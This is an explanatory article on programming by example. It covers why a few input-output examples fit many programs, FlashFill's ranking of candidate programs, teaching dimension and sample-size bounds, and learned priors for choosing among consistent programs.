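# Specifying a program by example: the ambiguity of input-output examples and how people choose them

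## Describing a program by input-output examples

Programming by example lets people get a computer program without writing it themselves. They supply a few inputs, each with its intended output, and a system finds a program that turns the inputs into the outputs. People use it mainly for small, repetitive data tasks, such as reformatting a column of names or extracting telephone numbers from messy text. The best-known version is FlashFill in Microsoft Excel. Researchers have worked on the idea since the 1960s, and a persistent difficulty is that a few examples usually fit many different programs, only one of which the person wants.

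### One example, several programs

A spreadsheet user has a column of full names and wants the first initials in the next column, so she types "G" beside "Gordon Freeman". *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes how FlashFill infers a program from that single pair. The program takes the first word of the input and then the first letter of that word. Excel can then run it on all the remaining rows.

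Other programs would have produced the same "G". One returns the first capital letter anywhere in the cell, and another prints "G" whatever the cell contains. On "Stephen Wolfram", the first-letter and first-capital programs both give "S", while the constant program still gives "G". If someone has mistyped a name further down the column as "alan Turing", the three programs give "a", "T" and "G" respectively. The original example doesn't determine which of these the owner would want, and she may well not have thought about it.

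The rule she has in mind is the *target program*. An *input-output example* is one input together with the output that the target program gives for it. A program h is *consistent* with a set of examples if h(x) = y for every example with input x and output y. It can do anything with other inputs, which is why "always print G" is consistent. A *program synthesizer* takes examples, or some other specification, and returns a program.

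It helps to treat the exchange as communication between a *teacher*, who chooses the examples, and a *learner*, who has to infer the rule from them. In Excel, the user is the teacher and the synthesizer is the learner, but a person can also be the learner and a machine can be the teacher.

Most learners favour some programs before they see any examples. A *prior* is a number for each program that expresses how plausible the learner considers it at that stage. After seeing examples, the learner gives every inconsistent program a probability of zero and divides the probability among the consistent ones in proportion to their priors. If the prior puts very little weight on constant programs, "always print G" is effectively ruled out after one example. The choice between first letter and first capital then depends only on their priors.

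### Arches and lists

Patrick Winston's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), describes a program that learned to recognise simple structures made of toy blocks. *Vision and Description*, part of a 1972 progress report by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, gives the steps by which the program learned "arch".

The teacher shows a brick lying across two upright bricks and labels the scene an arch. The program stores a network of the parts and their spatial relations. The next scene is the same except that the two uprights touch, and the teacher labels it "not an arch". The program compares the two networks, finds this difference, and marks contact between the uprights as forbidden. In the third scene, the uprights no longer support the top brick. The teacher labels this "not an arch" too, so the program marks support as required. In the fourth scene,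 a wedge replaces the top brick, and the teacher labels it an arch. The program searches its memory for the smallest class that contains both bricks and wedges, finds "prism", and describes an arch as a prism supported by two upright blocks that do not touch.

"Arch" is a yes-or-no rule. A case that satisfies such a rule is a *positive example*, and a case that does not is a *negative example*. Winston called the kind of negative example in the second and third scenes a "near miss", a term he was still teaching in *Lecture 15* (2010) of his MIT course. A near miss is useful because when it differs from a real arch in only one important relation, that relation must be the reason for the "no".

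What the program learned also depended on what was already in its memory. In another run, the teacher presented a stack of three blocks as a "column" and later a stack of four. The only class in memory that contained both "three" and "four" was "integer", so the program concluded that a column may have any number of blocks. With a concept of "small integer", it could have settled on that narrower class instead. Minsky and Papert add that the order of the examples mattered, and that a bad order could put the program "irreparably off the track".

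Other researchers in the 1970s tried to infer actual programs from examples, mostly in LISP, a programming language built around lists. Hardy (1975), in *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples*, described a system that inferred the function "obviously" intended by a single input-output pair. The quotation marks are Hardy's, and many different functions can fit a single pair. Shaw and colleagues (1975), in *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples*, also worked from single pairs.

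The most influential of these systems was THESYS, which Phillip Summers presented in *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* (1977). Suppose the task is to return the last item of a list, and the examples are [a] → a, [a, b] → b and [a, b, c] → c. THESYS first writes out the computation that turns each input into its output. If "head" means the first item of a list and "tail" means everything after it, the three computations are head(x), head(tail(x)) and head(tail(tail(x))). The system then finds conditions that tell the three inputs apart. Finally, it looks for a pattern. Here each computation is the previous one with one more "tail", so THESYS produces a recursive program that returns the item if the list has only one, and otherwise applies itself to the tail. This program works on lists of any length.

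Summers limited the ambiguity by restricting the class of programs. Kitzelmann and Schmid (2006), in *Inductive Synthesis of Functional Programs*, explain that his programs contained exactly one recursive function and one kind of test, which checks whether something is an indivisible item or a list with parts. Such a program can react to the shape of a list but not to the meaning of its contents. This restriction allows the first step to be calculated without searching or guessing. It also means that the system could learn to reverse a list but not to sort one. Kitzelmann and Schmid's own extension of the method needs its examples in order of complexity, beginning with the simplest case for which the target program has an answer, so the user has to know how to choose and order them. The range of programs that these methods could infer grew slowly, and interest declined in the mid-1980s. Work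 on learning programs from examples later resumed in other forms, including programs written in logic and programs that evolve by mutation and selection.

### FlashFill

Programming by demonstration, a separate line of work, was aimed at people who do not program. The user performs a task once or twice, and the system infers a routine from the actions. These systems had the same ambiguity, and *ValiAssist* (2026) describes two ways of handling it. SMARTedit represented all the programs that fit a demonstration and ranked them. Wrangler, a data-cleaning tool, relied on the user to resolve the ambiguity through previews and confirmations.

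FlashFill came out of a study of Excel help forums. Sumit Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, looked at how people there described the program they needed, and found that the most common form was input-output examples. One exchange is worth following in detail. A user wanted the telephone numbers out of rows like these:

- John DOE 3 Data [TS]865-000-0000 - - 453442-00 06-23-2009
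- A FF MARILYN 30'S 865-000-0030 4535871-00 07-07-2009
- A GEDA-MARY 100MG 865-001-0020 - - 5941-00 06-23-2009

The user's first examples all resembled the top row. The expert answered with a program that took the twelve characters after the first "]". The user reported that it failed on the second row, which has no bracket. The expert's next program found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right. On the third row the first hyphen is the one in "GEDA-MARY", so the program returned "EDA-MARY 100". The expert's last program looked for the first text matching the pattern ???-???-????, where each question mark stands for any character, and the user was satisfied.

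Each of these programs was consistent with the examples the expert had at the time. Gulwani concluded that users can't be expected to provide representative inputs in the first round, so a synthesizer has to work interactively and reach the right program in few rounds. He also pointed out that the expert could have required digits in place of the question marks, or even numbers that begin with 865. Those are different programs, but they may give identical results on every row the user has, in which case the ambiguity is harmless at least until new data arrives.

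Gulwani's synthesizer does the expert's job. It searches only programs in a *domain-specific language*, a small language that is built for one kind of task and limits which programs can be expressed. The user never sees this language. Its basic operations print a fixed piece of text, cut out the part of the input between two positions, and join such pieces together. It also has conditions and simple loops. A position is either a count of characters from one end of the text or a description of its surroundings, such as "just before the first number". For example, a program can get "6 OZ" from "O F TOMATO PASTE 6 OZ" by cutting from just before the first number to the end.

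*Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) cites the original FlashFill work on why a synthesizer searches a small language rather than all the programs of an ordinary one such as Python. An ordinary language has so many functions that can combine in unintuitive ways that the search becomes too complex and finds programs nobody wants. However, if the target program lies outside the small language, the synthesizer cannot find it, no matter how many examples the user gives.

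Even a small language leaves plenty of ambiguity. Gulwani lists several ways to extract "706" from "425-706-7709". A program can take the second number, the second-to-last run of letters and digits, or the text between the first and last hyphens. If the input gains a country code and becomes "1-425-706-7709", these three programs return "425", "706" and "425-706" respectively. The synthesizer therefore computes a compact representation of a set of consistent programs and ranks them, and the user adds an example when the result is wrong. Gulwani reports that this typically took one to four rounds, averaging under a tenth of a second each, whereas the forum exchanges had taken days.

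Microsoft put the feature into Excel 2013, and *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World* (2015) describes it as the first mass-market product of its kind. The user types an example, Excel previews the results for the remaining rows, and the user presses Enter to accept them. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, says that millions of people have benefited from the feature and that the ranking is crucial to its usability. A later version, FlashFill++, works with larger languages that include operations on dates and numbers.

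### Language models

Language models that write code loosened the restriction to small, purpose-built languages. They can also work from a description in ordinary language, according to *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022), which reports that human feedback on the code, given in dialogue, cut the error rate by up to half. Some systems, such as TF-Coder, take both a description and input-output examples.

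A single example remains ambiguous even to a more capable learner. *ValiAssist* is a system for checking the feedback that language models write on students' programs. An instructor revises the feedback on one submission, and the system infers a rule for applying the revision elsewhere. The revision shows what to change but not when to make the same change again, so the instructor still has to check where the inferred rule holds.

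Language models can now write both programs and examples, which raises the question of what makes an example good. Mattis, Böhme and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Examples* (2025), illustrate the choices with Python's function for sorting a list. Sorting the empty list correctly gives the empty list, but so would reversing it or leaving it alone. Sorting [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3] rules out programs that do either, but not one that sorts and also deletes duplicates. Mattis and colleagues also give a longer list in which the number 3 appears three times, and its correct output rules out that program. They introduce this list as an example of greater complexity and warn that extra length often adds little. Here the program is ruled out by the repeated number rather than the length, so a much shorter list with one repetition would have worked as well.

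### A game with four cells

Real programming languages are too large for anyone to list by hand every program consistent with a set of examples. Pu and colleagues use a game in which this is easy. The game has a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The target is a contiguous segment of one or more filled cells, and all other cells are empty. There are ten possible segments: four of length one, three of length two, two of length three and one of length four.

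An example gives the state of a single cell, such as "cell 1 filled" or "cell 3 empty". There are eight possible examples, and four of them are true for any target. The game is a tiny case of programming by example, where each segment is a program that takes a cell number and returns "filled" or "empty".

Suppose the teacher gives two examples, "cell 1 filled" and "cell 2 filled".

| Segment | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Consistent with both examples |
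|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ■ | □ | □ | □ | no |
| 0–1 | ■ | ■ | □ | □ | no |
| 0–2 | ■ | ■ | ■ | □ | yes |
| 0–3 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | yes |
| 1 | □ | ■ | □ | □ | no |
| 1–2 | □ | ■ | ■ | □ | yes |
| 1–3 | □ | ■ | ■ | ■ | yes |
| 2 | □ | □ | ■ | □ | no |
| 2–3 | □ | □ | ■ | ■ | no |
| 3 | □ | □ | □ | ■ | no |

Four segments remain: 0–2, 0–3, 1–2 and 1–3. The examples show that the two middle cells are in the segment but don't determine whether cells 0 and 3 are, and every combination of those two choices gives a legal segment.

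Pu and colleagues expect people to read the two filled cells as the ends of the segment and answer 1–2, although 0–3 is equally consistent with the examples. Which program should the system return when several are consistent with the examples? Which examples should the person give so that the system returns the program she has in mind?

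## How many programs fit a few examples, and how many examples leave only one

In the four-cell game, two filled cells in the middle leave four possible segments. For a program that works on text, the number of possibilities stays infinite however many examples the user gives.

### Infinitely many rivals

For any target program and any finite list of examples, a second program can reproduce every example and still differ from the target. For instance, it could print "Q" for one input that isn't on the list, say "Ada Lovelace", and otherwise do whatever the target does. Adding an example with that name would eliminate this program, but not the infinitely many others that make their exception for a different input. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, conclude that besides the examples, a learner needs a prior over programs and a description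 of the inputs on which the result should agree with the target.

With a finite number n of possible inputs and k possible outputs, there are kⁿ functions, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ of them fit any set of examples for m different inputs. For instance, a row of four cells, each filled or empty, has 2⁴ = 16 patterns. If every pattern is allowed, showing two cells always leaves four patterns, and the teacher has to show all four cells to leave only one.

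Requiring the filled cells to form a single segment reduces the 16 patterns to ten. More importantly, it makes one cell informative about another. Knowing that cells 0 and 3 are filled leaves four patterns without the rule but only one with it, because a segment has no gaps.

A small programming language with a cap on program length works the same way. It contains finitely many programs, so a finite number of examples is always enough. For each rival program, the teacher picks one input on which the rival and the target give different outputs. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, note that teaching a rule from a class of M rules never takes more than M − 1 examples. For a million programs, that limit is 999,999 examples. This method also assumes that the teacher can tell which programs behave differently from the target.

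### When are two programs the same?

Two programs can look different but give the same output for every input. If there are few possible inputs, one can check this by running both programs on all of them. Pu and colleagues did this for a small language whose programs draw patterns on a seven-by-seven grid. They counted programs that drew the same picture as one program, which left 17,976 different programs.

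No general method can tell whether two programs do the same thing on infinitely many inputs. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved a broader result about programs that produce sets of numbers. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide from an arbitrary program whether its set has the property. Being the same set that another given program produces is one such property.

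The same holds for programs that turn inputs into outputs. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program is equivalent to the target. For any program P, one can build a program Q that runs P to the end, ignores the result, and then returns whatever the target returns. Q is equivalent to the target if P eventually stops, but never returns anything if P runs forever. The checker would therefore reveal whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P.

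Rice adds that there are "special methods for particular functions", so people can often prove that two specific programs are equivalent. He also shows that the general problem remains even if every program is guaranteed to finish. Testing one input after another will then eventually reveal a difference if there is one, but will never end if there isn't.

Chan and Cotterell therefore replace equivalence with a measurable error, the probability that a program disagrees with the target on an input drawn from a fixed distribution. In a spreadsheet, this could be the share of rows that the program gets wrong.

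### Examples drawn at random

Suppose the learner sees N inputs drawn at random from the distribution, each with the target program's output. With probability at least 1 − d, every program that is consistent with all N examples has an error of at most

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/d)) / N

where p is that program's prior probability and ln is the natural logarithm. Chan and Cotterell credit the idea to a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues.

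The proof starts with a program that has error e. It agrees with the target on one random input with probability 1 − e, and on all N with probability (1 − e)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−Ne). If e is larger than the bound, exp(−Ne) is smaller than p × d. Adding p × d over all programs gives at most d, because the priors add to 1. So the chance that at least one program with an error above the bound agrees with the target on all N examples is at most d.

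To put numbers in, let the program have a prior of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. That is the prior of each program if the learner considers 2²⁰ programs equally plausible. Let d = 0.05, so that the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. Then ln(1/p) is 13.86 and ln(1/d) is 3.00, and the bound is 16.86/N. For an error of at most 5%, N has to be at least 338. Other values follow in the same way, all at 95% confidence:

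| Prior of the program | Examples for an error of at most 5% | Examples for an error of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand | 199 | 993 |
| 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million | 338 | 1,686 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion | 615 | 3,073 |

A program that is a million times less plausible under the prior needs fewer than twice as many examples. Reducing the error raises the number much more, since cutting it to a fifth takes five times as many examples. The bound holds even if the prior is inaccurate, as long as the learner fixes the prior before seeing the examples.

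The bound is a guarantee, and a learner may need far fewer examples. With ten equally plausible segments in the four-cell game, the formula gives 106 random examples for a 5% error, although looking at each cell once would be enough to identify the right segment. Still, random examples are slow to expose a program that is only occasionally wrong. A program that errs on 5% of inputs has an 86% chance of matching three random examples. It takes 59 to bring that chance below 5%, even if the program is the only alternative to the target. Spreadsheet users typically give one to four examples, so this kind of evidence alone can't explain a synthesizer's success.

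The 5% of inputs that a program gets wrong may also be exactly the cases that matter. Suppose one name in a thousand in the spreadsheet column begins with a lowercase letter by mistake. The first-letter and first-capital programs then differ on 0.1% of the rows and have a 71% chance of agreeing on all 338 random rows.

The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the examples came from. Chan and Cotterell had a language model generate plausible inputs, and they judged the resulting programs with a tool that searches for an input on which a program and the target differ. When they compared programs with the target on only a few generated inputs, the tool often found a difference even in programs that had matched on all of them. As the number of inputs rose from 2 towards 256, agreement became a much more reliable sign that the program was right.

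### Examples from an ideal teacher

A teacher who knows the target rule can convey it with far fewer examples than random selection would need. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a rule that answers "yes" to numbers at or above some threshold between 0 and 1. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, a learner needs around 1,000 random examples, because the average gap between n random numbers is about 1/n. A learner that can choose which numbers to ask about halves the remaining interval each time and needs about ten. A teacher needs only two examples at any precision: a "no" just below the threshold and a "yes" just above it, in this case no more than 0.001 apart.

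Researchers call the general problem *machine teaching*. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defined it as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target. In ordinary machine learning, an algorithm A turns a set of examples D into a result A(D). Machine teaching works in reverse. It starts with a known target t and looks for the best D, often the smallest, for which A(D) = t.

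Someone who already knows a rule may still need examples to teach it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues point out that knowing a rule doesn't always mean being able to write it in a form the learner accepts. For instance, someone may know exactly which information to extract from a set of web pages, and be able to pick excellent examples, but not be able to write the program that extracts it. Zhu and colleagues also describe a hostile use, in which an attacker sends a spam filter emails designed to make it learn to let certain spam through.

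The classic measure of how hard a rule is to teach is Goldman and Kearns's *teaching dimension*. A *teaching set* for a program is a set of examples that only that program is consistent with. Each program in a class has a smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the class is the size of the largest of these.

Goldman and Kearns require a teaching set to work for every learner that returns a program consistent with the examples. Otherwise the teacher and learner could cheat by numbering all the programs and inputs in advance and agreeing that an example with the seventh input means the seventh program. One example would then always be enough, but its output would be irrelevant.

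Every smallest teaching set in the four-cell game can be worked out by hand:

| Segment | A smallest teaching set | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 filled, 1 empty | 2 |
| 0–1 | 0 filled, 1 filled, 2 empty | 3 |
| 0–2 | 0 filled, 2 filled, 3 empty | 3 |
| 0–3 | 0 filled, 3 filled | 2 |
| 1 | 0 empty, 1 filled, 2 empty | 3 |
| 1–2 | 0 empty, 1 filled, 2 filled, 3 empty | 4 |
| 1–3 | 0 empty, 1 filled, 3 filled | 3 |
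| 2 | 1 empty, 2 filled, 3 empty | 3 |
| 2–3 | 1 empty, 2 filled, 3 filled | 3 |
| 3 | 2 empty, 3 filled | 2 |

The ten sets contain 28 examples, an average of 2.8, and the largest has four, so the teaching dimension is four. The full row needs only two examples, because if both end cells are filled, every cell between them must be filled too. Segment 1–2 needs all four cells. Without cell 0, the examples also fit segment 0–2. Without cell 1 they also fit segment 2, without cell 2 they fit segment 1, and without cell 3 they fit segment 1–3. So the pair "cell 1 filled, cell 2 filled", which Pu and colleagues expect people to read as segment 1–2, is only half of that segment's teaching set.

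The worst case stays at four examples however long the row is. A row of a million cells has about 500 billion segments, but the teacher can identify any of them by showing its two ends as filled and the cells just outside it as empty. Goldman and Kearns prove more generally that boxes in a d-dimensional grid have a teaching dimension of 2 + 2d, which counts two opposite corners and one point just outside each face. A rectangle on a flat grid therefore takes six examples.

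Other classes, including some that look simple, are much harder to teach. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, and the learner considers the rule "accept everyone" and 1,000 rules of the form "accept everyone except this customer". To teach "accept everyone", the teacher has to show every customer, because each example rules out only one exception. This is the M − 1 worst case. Teaching a rule with an exception takes one example, the customer it rejects. Goldman and Kearns show that removing the one hard rule from such a class lowers its teaching dimension to one. Teaching can therefore take many examples when the learner considers isolated exceptions possible, as with the program that was wrong only about Ada Lovelace.

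Most rules that people want to teach lie between these extremes. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, by Cakmak and Thomaz, a robot learned which pairs of paper shapes count as a "house". Each shape has a colour, a form and a size. Three of these six features matter, because the top piece must be pink and triangular and the bottom piece must be square. The best teaching strategy takes five examples.

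1. The teacher shows a house. Each of its six features may or may not be required, so 2⁶ = 64 rules remain.
2. The teacher shows another house that differs in all three features that don't matter. This leaves 2³ = 8 rules.
3. In three further examples, the teacher changes one required feature at a time and labels the result "not a house". Each of these examples halves the number of rules, from 8 to 4, 2 and 1.

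The last three examples are near misses of the kind Winston used to teach "arch". Most of the untrained people who taught the robot stopped while more than one rule still fit their examples.

Finding a smallest teaching set is also computationally hard. Each possible example eliminates certain rivals, and the teacher needs the fewest examples that together eliminate every rival. Goldman and Kearns show that this is equivalent to the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method that always solved it would also solve a large family of other difficult problems. If the teacher instead repeatedly picks the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals, the resulting set is larger than the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor.

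For some classes of programs, even the smallest set of examples that leaves only one is impractically large. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that for logical formulas built only from "and" and "or", the number of examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, even for formulas of modest length.

### Counting the length of the examples

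The teaching dimension counts every example equally, whatever its length. That is reasonable when an example is the state of one cell, but an example for a text program can be a single word or a whole book. *The teaching size* (Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2019) proposes measuring the total length of the inputs and outputs instead. A program's *teaching size* is the total length of the shortest set of examples from which the learner will identify it.

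They applied this to languages that can express any computation. No finite teaching set exists in such a language, so the learner needs a preference among consistent programs. Their learner tries all programs from shortest to longest, in alphabetical order within each length, and returns the first one that reproduces the examples within a time limit. The teacher then only has to rule out programs earlier in the list.

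Telle and colleagues tested the idea on a language with seven instructions, whose programs turn one string of 0s and 1s into another. One program moves the first symbol to the end, so 0100 becomes 1000. The learner can't identify it from this example because a shorter program gives the same output by dropping the first symbol and always adding a 0 to the end. A second example, 10010 → 00101, rules out that shorter program. It also fits another short program, which always adds a 1 instead, but the first example rules that one out. No single example rules out both, so the learner needs two to identify the program.

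The set with the fewest examples is not always the one with the fewest symbols. For another program in the same language, the shortest single example that works is 0000 → 10001, which has nine symbols. Together, the examples empty input → 01 and 1 → 1 also work, and they have only four symbols in total. Across 543 programs, Telle and colleagues found that allowing more than one example reduced the total length for 43 of them.

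The gap between the measures has no upper limit. A program that prints the same million symbols whatever the input may need only one example, but a user writing that example by hand would have to type a million symbols.

Telle and colleagues also compared the length of each example set, in bits, with the length of the program it identified, and found that the examples were usually shorter. They give this as a reason for teaching by example, since sending the examples can take fewer bits than sending the program. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the examples because it includes only programs that 15 bits of examples or fewer can identify, so it leaves out any short program that needs more. The saving also depends on a learner that can search thousands of programs in an order the teacher knows exactly.

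### What the teacher has to know

All of these small numbers depend on the teacher knowing which programs the learner considers. In the four-cell game, "cell 0 filled" and "cell 3 filled" are a teaching set for the full row only if the learner considers only patterns whose filled cells form one segment. If the learner also allows gaps, the same two examples leave four possibilities, and a teacher who doesn't know that gaps are allowed will stop too early. Excel users are in this position because they never see the language that the synthesizer searches.

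The teacher may also need to know how the learner chooses among the programs it considers. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, observe that earlier work on the teaching dimension assumed a learner that keeps every consistent hypothesis. Modern learning systems usually pick one hypothesis by optimisation, so the earlier results don't apply to them.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues give an example that is easy to put into numbers. A teacher wants a learner to find the rule y = 2x and shows it that x = 1 gives y = 2. A learner that fits the line by ordinary least squares gets a slope of 2. Ridge regression, a common method that pulls its estimates towards zero, gets a slope of 1 if the pull has strength 1. To produce the right slope, the teacher would have to give the false example that x = 1 gives y = 4. A true example with a large input comes close, since x = 100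 and y = 200 give a slope of 1.9998. If the teacher doesn't know how strong the pull is, no finite set of examples can teach the slope exactly. However, the teacher can ask the learner for a prediction, estimate the strength from its answer, and adjust the next example.

When the learner is a person, the teacher can only have a rough model of how they learn. Zhu reported an experiment in which people learned to sort items into two categories. Those who saw examples chosen to suit a psychological model of memory scored 72.5% on a test, against 69.8% for those who saw random examples. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the gap between two examples and a thousand.

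The results also assume that neither side makes mistakes. A learner that overlooks a consistent program, or forgets an earlier example, can return the wrong answer even from a perfect teaching set. A mistake by the teacher can be worse. Suppose she wants the full row and gives "cell 0 filled", then mistakenly gives "cell 3 empty". Only segments 0, 0–1 and 0–2 remain, and no further example can restore the target. Cakmak and Thomaz's robot tolerated such mistakes better because it kept the rules that agreed with the most examples, even if they didn't agree with all of them.

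## How a system picks one of the programs that fit

Excel users rarely type more than a few examples, so many programs usually still fit when the synthesizer has to return one. It ranks them and runs the one at the top. A ranking like this acts as a prior, and one line describes how the examples change it:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) if program h is consistent with the examples D, and 0 otherwise

Here P(h) is the prior probability of h, P(h | D) is its probability after the examples, and ∝ means "proportional to". If the first-letter program starts out ten times as plausible as the first-capital program, it stays ten times as plausible after any number of names for which the two programs give the same output.

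### Short programs and few constants

The oldest kind of ranking looks at how a program is written, and its simplest version puts the shortest program first. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (Ellis and Gulwani, 2017) traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on induction. The ranking can be expressed as a prior that gives a program L bits long a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the program's prior probability.

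Gulwani and Jain (2017), in *Programming by Examples*, recommend two preferences that help in many domains, one for small programs and one for programs with few constants (fixed pieces of text such as "G"). The two can conflict, because printing a constant is often the shortest way to reproduce a single example.

On about 300 tasks from real customers, Gulwani and Jain compared the shortest program with one assembled at random from parts that fit the examples, and with the top program in a ranking learned from about 75 other tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which each was correct.

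| Top program chosen by | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest length | 2.4% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| Random assembly | 14.2% | 53.7% | 77.0% | 86.6% |
| Learned ranking | 69.2% | 91.4% | 96.5% | 98.6% |

With one example, the shortest program was right less often than a random one. This is probably because a constant program, which prints the example's output whatever the input, always fits and takes only one operation. With a second example that had a different output, no constant program fit, and the shortest program did much better than a random one.

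A second example also helped more than a better ranking. The shortest program after two examples was right more often than the learned ranking's top program after one. But users prefer not to type a second example, and Ellis and Gulwani report that Microsoft refused to ship FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from a single example.

### "Ms Wolfram"

In an example from Pu and colleagues, a user gives "Mr Feynman" as the output for "Richard Feynman". A synthesizer with no preferences might print "Mr Feynman" on every row. Penalising constants discourages this but can cause a different error. A FlashFill-like system that penalised constants copied as much of the output as it could from the input, including the "r" in "Mr", which it found in "Richard". Its program therefore printed "M", then a letter from the first name, then the surname, which turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

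Ellis and Gulwani report the same failure first-hand in PROSE, a Microsoft library that grew out of FlashFill and its successors. Given the example "Rebecca" → "Dr. Rebecca", PROSE inferred a program that turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". They attribute the error to two preferences that are sensible separately but together ranked the wrong program first. PROSE penalised constants, and its engineers had also tuned it to favour programs that extract the beginning of a cell, because users so often want that.

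Changing the size of the penalty doesn't fix this, as an invented prior shows. Suppose each constant character adds 3 bits to a program's length and each letter taken from the input adds 2. Both candidate programs for "Mr Feynman" end with the surname, so only the beginning matters. Printing "Mr" and a space takes 9 bits. Printing "M", taking a letter from the first name and printing a space takes 8, which makes the wrong program twice as plausible as the right one. If a letter from the input adds 4 bits instead, the wrong program's beginning takes 10 bits and the right program becomes more plausible.

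But other users need the opposite. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes an Excel user who wanted "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser". The "M" should come from the input, so that Louis Johnson becomes "L.Johnson". With the original bit counts, taking the letter from the input and printing a full stop takes 5 bits, while printing "M." takes 6, so the system picks the right program. With the new bit counts, the totals are 7 and 6, and Louis Johnson becomes "M.Johnson". No single pair of bit counts handles both cases, because the title requires a letter from the input to take more bits than a constant letter, and the initial requires it to take fewer.

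### Learning the ranking from past tasks

Singh and Gulwani's solution was to make the score depend on a letter's surroundings. In their version of the title task, "Roger" becomes "Mr. Roger". The "r" in "Mr." is a single character between "M" and a full stop, and neither of those occurs in "Roger", so the "r" is probably a constant too. The "M" in "M.Sipser" is probably copied, because it is a capital in both the input and the output, and users often extract the first capital. Singh and Gulwani turned clues like these into numerical features and scored each program by a weighted sum of them.

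They also found a way to learn the weights without asking anyone to write the correct programs. Each task came with five examples. A program counts as correct if it fits all five and incorrect if it fits one but not all. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that, as often as possible, the highest-scoring correct program scores higher than every incorrect one. Any correct program can come first, since all of them give the user the right outputs.

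Scoring the programs one at a time would take too long. FlashFill finds more than ten million programs from the single example "Roger" → "Mr. Roger", including more than 1,000 ways to get the "r" from the input and more than 10,000 ways to get "Roger". It stores them as a graph with ten positions, one before each of the output's nine characters and one at the end. A link between two positions holds every way of producing the text between them, and any route from the first position to the last gives complete programs. The system finds the best option on each link and then the best route. The learned ranking added about 20 milliseconds per task on average.

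In Singh and Gulwani's tests, a learned ranking of programs needed about 1.5 examples per task on average, compared with 4.17 for a hand-written preference for the smallest and simplest program. In one run with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking needed only one example for 91 of them, while the hand-written ranking always needed more than one. Each task had only five examples, and the hand-written ranking used all five on 72 tasks, so 4.17 is probably an underestimate and the real gap is probably larger.

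Learning a prior doesn't help if its features don't capture what is wrong with a program. When Ellis and Gulwani learned a prior from the structure of programs alone, it led to the same mistake with "Do. Oliver". They added two kinds of evidence from running the programs.

A system can also judge a program by its *execution trace*, the record of the steps it takes. The faulty program takes the "R" from "Rebecca" and then all of "Rebecca", so it reads the same letter twice. People rarely want that, and a penalty for overlapping extractions was enough to correct this case. The penalty wouldn't rule out the program behind "Ms Wolfram", though, because that program takes one letter from "Stephen" and then "Wolfram", which don't overlap.

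The other kind of evidence is the output on rows that the user hasn't filled in. Suppose the user wants the years from these three cells and types only the first answer, 1993:

- Missing page numbers, 1993
- 64-67, 1995
- 1992 (1-27)

Taking the first number from each cell gives 1993, 64 and 1992. Taking the last gives 1993, 1995 and 27. A program that looks for a year gives three years. Ellis and Gulwani's system describes the outputs with patterns such as "digits" or "name", and generally scores a program higher if a few patterns cover all its outputs. A long column of names would help the system in the Feynman case as well. "Ms Wolfram" looks fine by itself, but the same program also produces "Ma Turing" and "Mg Hopper".

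The methods were tested on 447 tasks of transforming text and 488 of extracting a table from a log file. A task counted as solved only if every output was right.

| Basis of the ranking | Transforming text | Extracting tables |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| PROSE's hand-made ranking | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| Learned, from program structure | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Learned, from outputs | 66.5% | 68.2% |
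| Learned, from execution traces | 46.1% | not applicable |
| Learned, from all of these | 83.5% | 69.2% |

PROSE's engineers had tuned its ranking to these same tasks, whereas the learned rankings were tested on tasks they hadn't trained on. For both kinds of task, a program's outputs were better evidence than its structure, so what a program does to the user's own data can matter more than how natural its code looks. The figures measure only the final choice, because Ellis and Gulwani gave each task more examples until a correct program appeared among PROSE's top 1,000.

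### Where the examples came from

All these rankings ignore how the examples arose, which can also be evidence. Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* compares two assumptions a learner can make when it sees positive examples of a yes-or-no rule.

Under *weak sampling*, some process unrelated to the rule picks the inputs, and someone then labels them. The choice of inputs reveals nothing about the rule, so the learner only discards inconsistent rules, as in the formula above. Under *strong sampling*, the examples are random draws from the cases that satisfy the rule. If a rule h covers |h| cases, each of them has a probability of 1/|h| of coming up. For n independent draws, the probabilities multiply, and every consistent rule gets

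P(h | D) ∝ P(h) / |h|ⁿ

Narrower rules therefore gain over wider ones, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*.

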